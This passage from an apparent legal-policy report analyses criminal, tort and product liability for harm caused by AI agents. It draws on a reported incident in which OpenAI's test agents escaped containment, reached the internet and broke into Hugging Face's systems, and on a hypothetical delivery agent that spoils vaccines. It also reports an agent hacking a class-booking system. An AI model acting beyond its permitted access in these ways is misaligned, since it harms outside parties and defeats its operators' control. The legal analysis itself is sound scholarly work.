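METR's findings have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the public evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes mainly from the company.

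### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What agents had done | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Compromised an internal software service the day before | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
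| 5 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Responders found that agents had administrator-level control and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed cybersecurity tests after adding restrictions |
| 17 July | Broken into Hugging Face | Staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Broken into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert, connected the tests to Hugging Face's breach and told the company |

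OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement publicly on 21 July.

Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach or was practically certain it would happen. The message of 17 July suggests the opposite, because staff were asking whether OpenAI was one of the victims.

It is less clear whether anyone was reckless. By 5 July, staff knew that agents in this test had taken control of an internal system, and staff resumed testing two days later. But they had removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker, which suggests they thought they had dealt with the danger. The agents then used a different weakness. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone recognised a serious risk to outsiders and chose to ignore it.

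Negligence would be easier to argue than intent. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The knowledge was also spread among people. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board, although responders had seen agents using one in June. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew. Other courts have resisted combining several employees' innocent knowledge into one guilty state of mind. If each person at OpenAI saw only part of the danger, the company might have had enough information to stop the tests even though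 no individual was reckless.

### Intentional access under the hacking statute

A central offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

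OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into the test software, which OpenAI had permission to attack. Someone who hires a locksmith to open their own front door does not intend a burglary, even if the locksmith also opens the neighbour's. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that the current statute was not a suitable basis for charges over these incidents.

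Cohen and colleagues are more willing to consider liability. They point to a provision that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage", and suggest that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. They may be right about the damage, but the provision also requires intentional access, and proving that OpenAI was reckless about what its agents might do would not prove that it intended the access.

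The same difficulty limits the precedents they cite. *United States v. Morris* (1991) upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program spread across thousands of computers and crashed many of them. He had not intended the damage, but the court held that only the access had to be intentional. Morris designed the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent the software update that allegedly caused the damage.

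Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents could do. After several incidents, Kajunju thinks, the next one is at least "knowing".

Suppose one in every 100,000 of the delivery agent's actions breaks into someone else's system. The freight manager's agent takes 3,000 actions a week, so the chance of a break-in that week is about 3%. If the developer has 1,000 customers like the freight company, it can expect about 30 break-ins a week. The developer is therefore practically certain that some of its agents will break into a system that week, but the manager is not practically certain that the freight company's agent will.

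Courts don't usually treat this sort of statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular wrong. A construction company may be nearly certain that someone will die if it builds towers for decades, but it doesn't knowingly kill the worker who falls. Kajunju's argument is stronger for recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk rather than near certainty. Each new incident makes that awareness harder to deny, but doesn't prove that anyone intended a particular agent to enter a particular system.

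Victims can bring private lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same intent requirement. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which applies to people who knowingly access a system and use it without permission. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order to prevent further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

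In June, before the breach, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. A president can set prosecutors' priorities, but can't remove an element of a crime that Congress wrote into a statute.

### Ohm's testimony and Weil's warning

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

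Substituting employees would leave the damage to Hugging Face unchanged but supply the missing mental element. Employees who wrote that they knew they were exceeding their task would have guilty minds, and a court might then attribute their crimes to OpenAI. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking laws. He suggested relying on state tort law and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and encouraged Congress to make developers liable without proof of fault. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also concludes that Congress may have to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

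Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) reports this warning in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, along with the Trump administration's view that existing liability laws are a better way to make AI safe than new rules.

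Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes that require intent. Hugging Face might still have a negligence claim against OpenAI, and the clinic in the delivery example doesn't have to show that anyone meant to spoil its vaccines. But compensation can't fully replace criminal law, because a prosecution can express public condemnation and doesn't depend on a victim who can afford to sue.

### Ferguson's view that an agent is a tool

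Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, rejects the idea that an agent's independence should protect the company using it. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it, and said people wouldn't ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson also criticised humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused.

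Comparing agents to tools is a good answer to a company that blames its agent, but it is less helpful for establishing intent. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If the agents are tools, only humans' states of mind can count, and no human seems to have intended the breach. Ferguson's view that the company should answer for the breach is compatible with Ohm's view that the hacking statute is a poor way to make it do so.

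Consumer protection law suits Ferguson's view better because it usually doesn't require intent. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Both tests concern a practice's effects on consumers, who suffer the same injury whether or not the company meant it. If an AI company promised to keep its agents contained and didn't, the FTC could call the promise deceptive without proving that anyone had planned to break it.

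The FTC would still have to show an injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a business, so the agency might concentrate on users whose private data the agents obtained. The FTC also generally has to prove actual or implied knowledge before a court can impose civil penalties for breaking one of its rules, so an order to improve safeguards is easier to obtain than a punishment.

Zweifel-Keegan writes that by 2 October, news reports had confirmed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The inquiry reportedly covers their safety controls, their handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside test environments. The investigation doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

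Ferguson had earlier opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with a product. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running its own agents and the harm had already happened, so Ferguson can treat the two cases differently without contradiction.

### Looking for the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made in April 2017 while nobody was watching. B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's exchange. A fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

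Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the traders on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But both sides had traded by computer, and no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the program's author, Maxime Boonen, had known. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs, so its trades could be traced to Boonen's choices in writing it. The majority asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known that it would trade at such prices only if the other side was mistaken, and had tried to take advantage of this. They found that he had not, and Quoine lost.

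This approach is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent can take different steps each time it runs the same instruction, and no programmer chose those steps in advance. Several people could also be considered the equivalent of Boonen. The developer's engineers trained the model but may never have heard of the freight company, while the manager who wrote the instruction doesn't know how the model works.

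The manager is probably the closer match if the instruction caused the harm. An instruction to "free up a slot at any cost, and don't tell me how" would be good evidence of a guilty state of mind, but an instruction to "reduce late deliveries" would not. Someone who neither wrote the instruction nor chose the agent's permissions, and only watched it work, would bear little responsibility under *Quoine* unless they learned of the danger before the harmful act.

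Under *Quoine*, a court therefore knows whose mind to examine, but it may find no relevant knowledge or intent there. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That approach suits agents better, since a company couldn't keep an obviously mistaken bargain just because no human noticed the mistake at the time. But it would be a poor basis for criminal punishment, since it could make someone guilty because of what they learned after the act was complete.

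Quoine was also a dispute about contracts. It gives no direct guidance on whether someone has committed a crime.

### Punishing people who had the power to prevent a violation

*United States v. Park* (1975), by contrast, involved a federal food law that makes some violations crimes without proof of intent or knowledge. Inspectors found signs of rodents in food warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. John Park, its president, had left sanitation to subordinates, but prosecutors charged him personally. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250.

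Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, a person can be guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or correct it promptly, and they failed to do so. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation has a defence. Park was not powerless, since he had received a warning about one warehouse, and evidence of earlier problems at another suggested that he could not simply rely on his subordinates.

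The doctrine fits the problem of supervision better than *Quoine* does, because liability depends on a person's power instead of their thoughts. The freight manager couldn't increase the 8 hours of supervision or make the agent flag more actions, but the executive who set those limits could. If a law of this kind covered break-ins by agents, the executive would be the more natural defendant and would gain nothing by avoiding the records.

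At OpenAI, the same legal test would focus on whoever had the authority to stop the tests after 27 June or to prevent them from resuming on 7 July. It wouldn't matter whether they had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. A junior employee who could only recommend a halt would have a much better defence than an executive who could order one.

The defence would protect supervisors only if courts defined power realistically. Almost every supervisor can switch an agent off, so a prosecutor could argue that none is powerless. But an off switch is little use against something as fast as the PocketOS deletion, so a fair test would be whether the defendant had practical control. Supervisors couldn't count on courts adopting that test, because American courts have set a demanding standard in food cases, where *Park* refers to a duty of "foresight and vigilance".

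The doctrine also raises a question of fairness, because courts can use it to convict people who meant no harm and didn't know about the violation. This is easier to accept when the penalty is a $250 fine than when it is prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives, Jack and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak.

*Park* can't establish liability under the hacking statute when no human intended the access. The food law in that case required no mental state for the crime charged, whereas the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. A court can't remove that requirement just because the defendant was a senior officer; Congress would have to pass a new law.

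### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the September hearing. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

The standard for operators is recklessness. Roll Call reports that Hawley's plan would make users liable for reckless deployment and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to anyone who deploys an agent to commit crimes. The freight manager would therefore be at risk if they ran the agent again after seeing it try stolen passwords, but not if the break-in was entirely unexpected. Liability also depends on whether "operator" means the company that deploys the agent or the employee who types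 the instruction. If it means the employee, the bill could punish a supervisor for running an agent on the company's terms.

Accounts of the standard for developers differ. Roll Call, reporting on the plan as Hawley announced it, describes liability for "reckless" design. Stanciuc describes the bill as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The difference could decide a case, because a developer that never considered a danger may have failed to set reasonable limits without being reckless in the usual sense of consciously ignoring a risk.

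Under either standard, a prosecutor or claimant could focus on OpenAI's decision to test the agents with reduced safeguards, or to resume the tests on 7 July, without having to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to access Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it couldn't have shifted the blame to a customer. It could still have argued that its precautions were reasonable, or that no one had recognised the remaining risk.

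The bill would leave other gaps. If a careful developer supplied an agent to a careful operator and the agent still broke into another company's system, neither the developer nor the operator would be at fault under these standards. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A law about hacking also wouldn't help the clinic, because the delivery agent didn't break into anything when it sent the vaccines to a warm depot.

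A separate bill with a similar name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, mainly concerns agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when such an agent exceeds its authority.

The Hawley-Murphy bill was before the Senate in October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement could help where those laws depend on carelessness or injury to consumers, but not where they require intent and no human intended the act.

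## Liability without fault

If everyone at the freight company was careful, the clinic can recover its $200,000 only under a rule that doesn't depend on carelessness. The main candidates are vicarious, product and strict liability, which differ in what the clinic would have to prove and who would pay.

| Basis of the claim | What the clinic must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant was careless, and this caused the loss | Whoever was careless |
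| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong in the course of the work | The employer |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the loss | The manufacturer, or sometimes another business that supplied the product |
| Strict liability | The defendant's activity caused the loss | Whoever the law names |

Lawyers sometimes also call vicarious and product liability strict, because the company that pays need not have done anything wrong. But a claim about an AI agent can still fail, because vicarious liability requires that someone committed a wrong, and product liability requires that a product was defective.

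### Vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer

If a dispatcher carelessly sends vaccines to a warm depot, the clinic can sue the freight company without showing that its managers made a mistake. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, that claim fails because the agent owes no legal duties and so can't commit a wrong. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises an article by Adrian McCullagh, who argues that "AI agent" is a technological label, not an accurate legal description, because an AI system can't give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility.

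The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rules out vicarious liability for AI systems for the same reason. An employer can still be vicariously liable when an employee uses an AI tool negligently (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). If the vaccine route had been among the 60 flagged actions and the manager had approved it without reading it, the company would have to pay. The clinic's lawyers therefore have a reason to look for fault in the manager, even though they want the company's money. Vicarious liability moves the cost from employee to employer, but it can still encourage people to blame the nearest human.

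The Taskforce's final statement adds another route to liability, the non-delegable duty. An organisation with such a duty remains liable if it hands the work to someone else who does it badly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the people running the lesson had been negligent.

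The Taskforce's example is a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can try to recover some of the money from them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

The right outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. *Woodland* still required someone to have been negligent, and an AI tool can't be, so a court that held the trust liable would be extending that decision. Non-delegable duties are also rare, and mostly protect people in someone else's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. English courts have held businesses that look after goods for payment to a similar duty, but in those cases an employee or contractor had done something wrong.

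### Judging the agent as if it were a person

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a way to assign liability when there is no wrongdoer. Courts would judge an AI agent's actions by an objective standard and hold the people or companies that used it responsible, much as employers are held responsible for their employees. The standard would depend on the job, so an agent managing someone's money as a trustee would have to meet the very high standard the law sets for trustees. Where liability depends on intention, courts would presume that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

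Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect their freedom. For instance, speakers who feared liability for every innocent mistake might keep quiet, so American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases. AI programs have no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

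In the delivery example, a court would ask whether a reasonable dispatcher would have sent the vaccines through a warm depot. No reasonable dispatcher would, so the company would pay. The clinic would probably recover damages even if the agent had merged two bookings and lost the refrigeration label, because a careful clerk would have kept the label.

This approach would also stop a company from escaping liability by replacing careless dispatchers with an agent. If the dispatchers had ruined four $200,000 loads a year and the agent ruined one, the company would still pay $600,000 a year less, but it would compensate the owners of the load the agent ruined.

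However, Ayres and Balkin also describe their standard as requiring reasonable care from the people who design and use AI. For false statements by language models, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and ask whether the designers were negligent. Under that version, the gap in the clinic example would remain. The proposal closes it only if courts compare the agent's act with a human's, regardless of how careful the agent's designers and users were.

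Some proposals do make that comparison. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable to injured outsiders if the AI's act would have been negligent or intentional had a human done it. Developers could be liable even if they had exercised considerable care. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think this can achieve the practical effects of legal personhood without giving AI systems that status.

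### Treating the output as the company's own

The German court that ruled on Google's AI search summaries in June 2026 avoided the problem differently, by treating the summaries as Google's own statements. It therefore didn't need to find a separate wrongdoer whose conduct Google could be liable for.

Two years earlier, Air Canada had tried to avoid liability for a discount its chatbot promised a customer by arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, but it held the airline liable for negligence because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

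Attribution works well for statements because publishing a false statement can itself be wrongful. But even if a court treated the rerouting of the delivery as the freight company's own act, the clinic would still have to show that the act was wrongful, which usually means careless.

The German approach could be expensive. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The calculation assumes every Google search produces a summary, so the real number is lower, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second could lead to many claims.

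The Taskforce's approach to defamation depends more on the facts. A company that only licensed its model to others might count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This ties liability to control, but only to control over what happens after the first publication.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the "separate entity" argument. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature gives the example of a company whose navigation system accelerates and injures a pedestrian. If the pedestrian shows that the design or testing was flawed, the company can't avoid liability by blaming the AI's "decision".

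The pedestrian still has to show the flaw. The website Humanoid Liability notes that defendants can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it, or that they took ordinary care, so a careful freight company would still win. The law's practical effect may be modest because, according to the legislative analysis, defendants had been relying on other arguments and the bill removed a defense that courts had not yet tested.

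### The EU's product liability directive

Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the maker's behaviour. The European Union adopted its first product liability directive in 1985. A revised version, Directive 2024/2853, will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and Covington (2025) notes that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault.

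Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring them under the new ones. Developers update AI agents often, so the directive could cover many existing agents fairly soon.

If a patient falls ill after receiving one of the spoiled vaccines and sues the delivery agent's developer, the patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

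The patient probably has no access to the developer's test results. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

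A further presumption covers cases too technical to prove in the normal way. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, they may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address much of the difficulty that opaque models create, but they don't make developers pay for every harm. An agent that makes one dangerous decision in 300,000 actions might be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so foreseeability still matters even though liability doesn't require fault. Member states can withdraw that defence for some products.

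The clinic can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to data or property, except property used only for professional purposes. The patient can sue the developer but usually can't sue the freight company, because a company that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer. A company can become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent or sells it under its own brand.

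The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear losses caused by the bank's AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent as its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if it lost their money.

Member states have been slow to put the directive into national law. In January 2026, HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* found fragmented progress in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many states were still not making progress. A private party can't enforce a directive directly against another private party, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line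 with the directive where they can.

Britain isn't bound by the revised directive. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A navigation system built into a truck would be covered, but the same software sold as an online service generally wouldn't. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules.

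### The directive that Europe abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Businesses as well as individuals could have relied on it, so it might have helped the clinic. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

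Recent incidents involving agents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new law. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are divided. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

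The comparison works for an agent that deletes a database when asked to tidy a folder, but less well for one that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. An exploding charger is clearly defective, but people can reasonably disagree about whether one bad route in 300,000 actions makes an agent defective.

### Three American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Drug & Device Law (2025) identifies four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The two negligence claims depend on carelessness. For strict liability, Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that a claimant may be able to establish a defect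 by inference, without identifying exactly what it was.

The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so the clinic might be able to use it. The clinic would normally have to sue the developer, because under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer counts as a developer only if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. But if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money. The clinic could then sue the freight company, which would bear the risk of choosing a supplier that couldn't pay.

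Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for outsiders to sue. The clinic would therefore be better placed than under the AI LEAD Act. But the text Trahan released on 7 October 2026 is only a discussion draft.

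The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill for legislatures in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that the bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over any 12 months.

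Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. Developers couldn't argue that a model acted on its own, or use contracts to make their customers cover the cost. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

The threshold is far too high to help the clinic. Suppose the delivery agent's developer has 1,000 customers like the freight company, each of which reviews the flagged actions and still has an expected loss of $1,000 a week. Their expected losses would total about $52 million a year, around a twentieth of what the bill requires. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published the bill in July with a companion bill on product liability, which is closer to what the clinic needs. The companion bill would allow courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers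 jointly liable, with each one's final share depending on its contribution.

### When a careful company should not use the agent

The clearest economic argument for strict liability concerns whether to use an agent at all. In the delivery example, reviewing the flagged actions costs $250 a week and leaves an expected loss of $1,000. Suppose the agent is worth $800 a week to the freight company before these costs, and this review is the only worthwhile precaution.

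| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent to the company | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of review | $250 | $250 |
| Expected compensation the company pays | $0 | $1,000 |
| Company's expected gain or loss | $550 gain | $450 loss |
| Expected loss left with cargo owners | $1,000 | $0 |

Under negligence the company uses the agent, because it bears only $250 of the $1,250 weekly cost. The full cost exceeds the agent's value by $450 a week. Under strict liability the company bears the full cost and does not use the agent. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the agent is worth between $250 and $1,250 a week.

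A court could in principle reach the same result through negligence. Giving up the agent would cost the company $550 a week and avert $1,000 of harm, so using it would be negligent under Hand's formula. But courts usually ask how carefully someone did something, not whether it was worth doing, and they rarely know what an agent is worth to the company. The economist Steven Shavell made this general argument for strict liability in 1980.

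Strict liability doesn't always stop companies from using agents. If the company adds the booking rule that blocks refrigerated loads from warm depots, at $58 a week, the expected loss falls to $100. The total cost is then $408, and the company gains $392 a week even though it pays for every loss. It also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

### Innovation and safer agents

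One objection is that strict liability would discourage useful technology. The Fulcrum describes a 2026 federal policy framework that urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Calo thinks negligence liability can still encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

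The objection has some force when other people benefit from the agent. Suppose the company's customers gain $600 a week from more punctual deliveries, but the company can't charge them for it. The agent is then worth using, because its total benefit is $1,400 and it costs $1,250. Under strict liability the company would still not use it, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. But customers who value punctuality may accept a higher price. And if the public wants to encourage the technology, it isn't obvious why the clinic should fund it.

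Strict liability that applies only to AI could also keep people in jobs that agents do more safely. Suppose dispatchers cause $2,000 of damage a week through accidents that involve no negligence. The agent would cause half as much, but the company would have to pay for the agent's accidents and not for the dispatchers'. It might keep the dispatchers for that reason alone.

Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same strict rule to both. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a human would also help, because the company would pay for harm the agent caused only where it would have paid had a dispatcher caused it. But some harm would again go uncompensated.

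### Insurance and companies that can't pay

Insurance can turn an unpredictable loss into a regular expense. A freight company facing an expected loss of $1,000 a week might pay about $62,000 a year for cover, including the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that offered a discount for blocking warm depots would give the company another reason to block them. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) argues that insurance probably won't work this way without liability, since companies that don't have to pay for harm have little reason to insure against it.

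Strict liability makes someone pay for the risk from AI agents, but that risk is harder to insure than the risk from trucks. It is harder to price because insurers have decades of data on road accidents but little on a model released last month. Many losses may also happen at once. If one faulty update caused 1,000 customers to each lose a $200,000 load in the same week, the insurer would owe $200 million.

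A company also can't pay more than it has. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that once a potential harm exceeds that amount, a larger harm would cost the company nothing extra. Consider a developer that can pay $10 billion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million of it.

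Noema suggests using punitive damages to make up the difference. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would make the company pay for the larger risk as well. If this developer has one such incident every 100 years on average, adding $900 million to the damages for each one would supply the missing $9 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts could do this even in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability, without proof of malice.

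To do this calculation, a court would need to know how likely the catastrophe was and how often warnings occur, and nobody can currently estimate either with much confidence. The approach also fails if no warning precedes the catastrophe. For risks on this scale, compulsory insurance or limits on what a developer may release could be more dependable than damages awarded afterwards.

### Developer or deployer

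Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. One reason is that both influence what an agent does. An ordinary user may also be involved. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

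Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear such risks. Drexel University law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to carry primary responsibility. But Lior thought companies that host or deploy models might deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

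In the delivery example, the freight company can change its booking system to block warm depots for $58 a week. Suppose the developer could also train the agent to respect unwritten constraints for $520,000 a year, or $10 a week for each of its 1,000 customers, and that this would halve the remaining risk. Making only the developer or only the deployers pay for accidents could be a mistake, because whichever side doesn't pay has less reason to reduce the risk.

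They could solve this by contract. For example, the developer might charge more to customers that don't block unsuitable depots. But a small customer may not know what to ask for, and a powerful developer can write terms that make its customers bear the cost. Making both companies liable to the clinic, and letting them divide the cost according to what each could have prevented, would preserve both incentives. The clinic could also be paid without first working out who did what, although the companies might then spend years arguing about their shares.

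### What payment leaves undone

Under strict liability, the clinic could recover its $200,000 without anyone explaining why the vaccines were in a warm depot. The company might just pay, particularly if its insurer thought settling would be cheaper than investigating. Legal liability is only one sense of responsibility, and paying the clinic doesn't give it the answers it is owed or show that anyone deserves blame.

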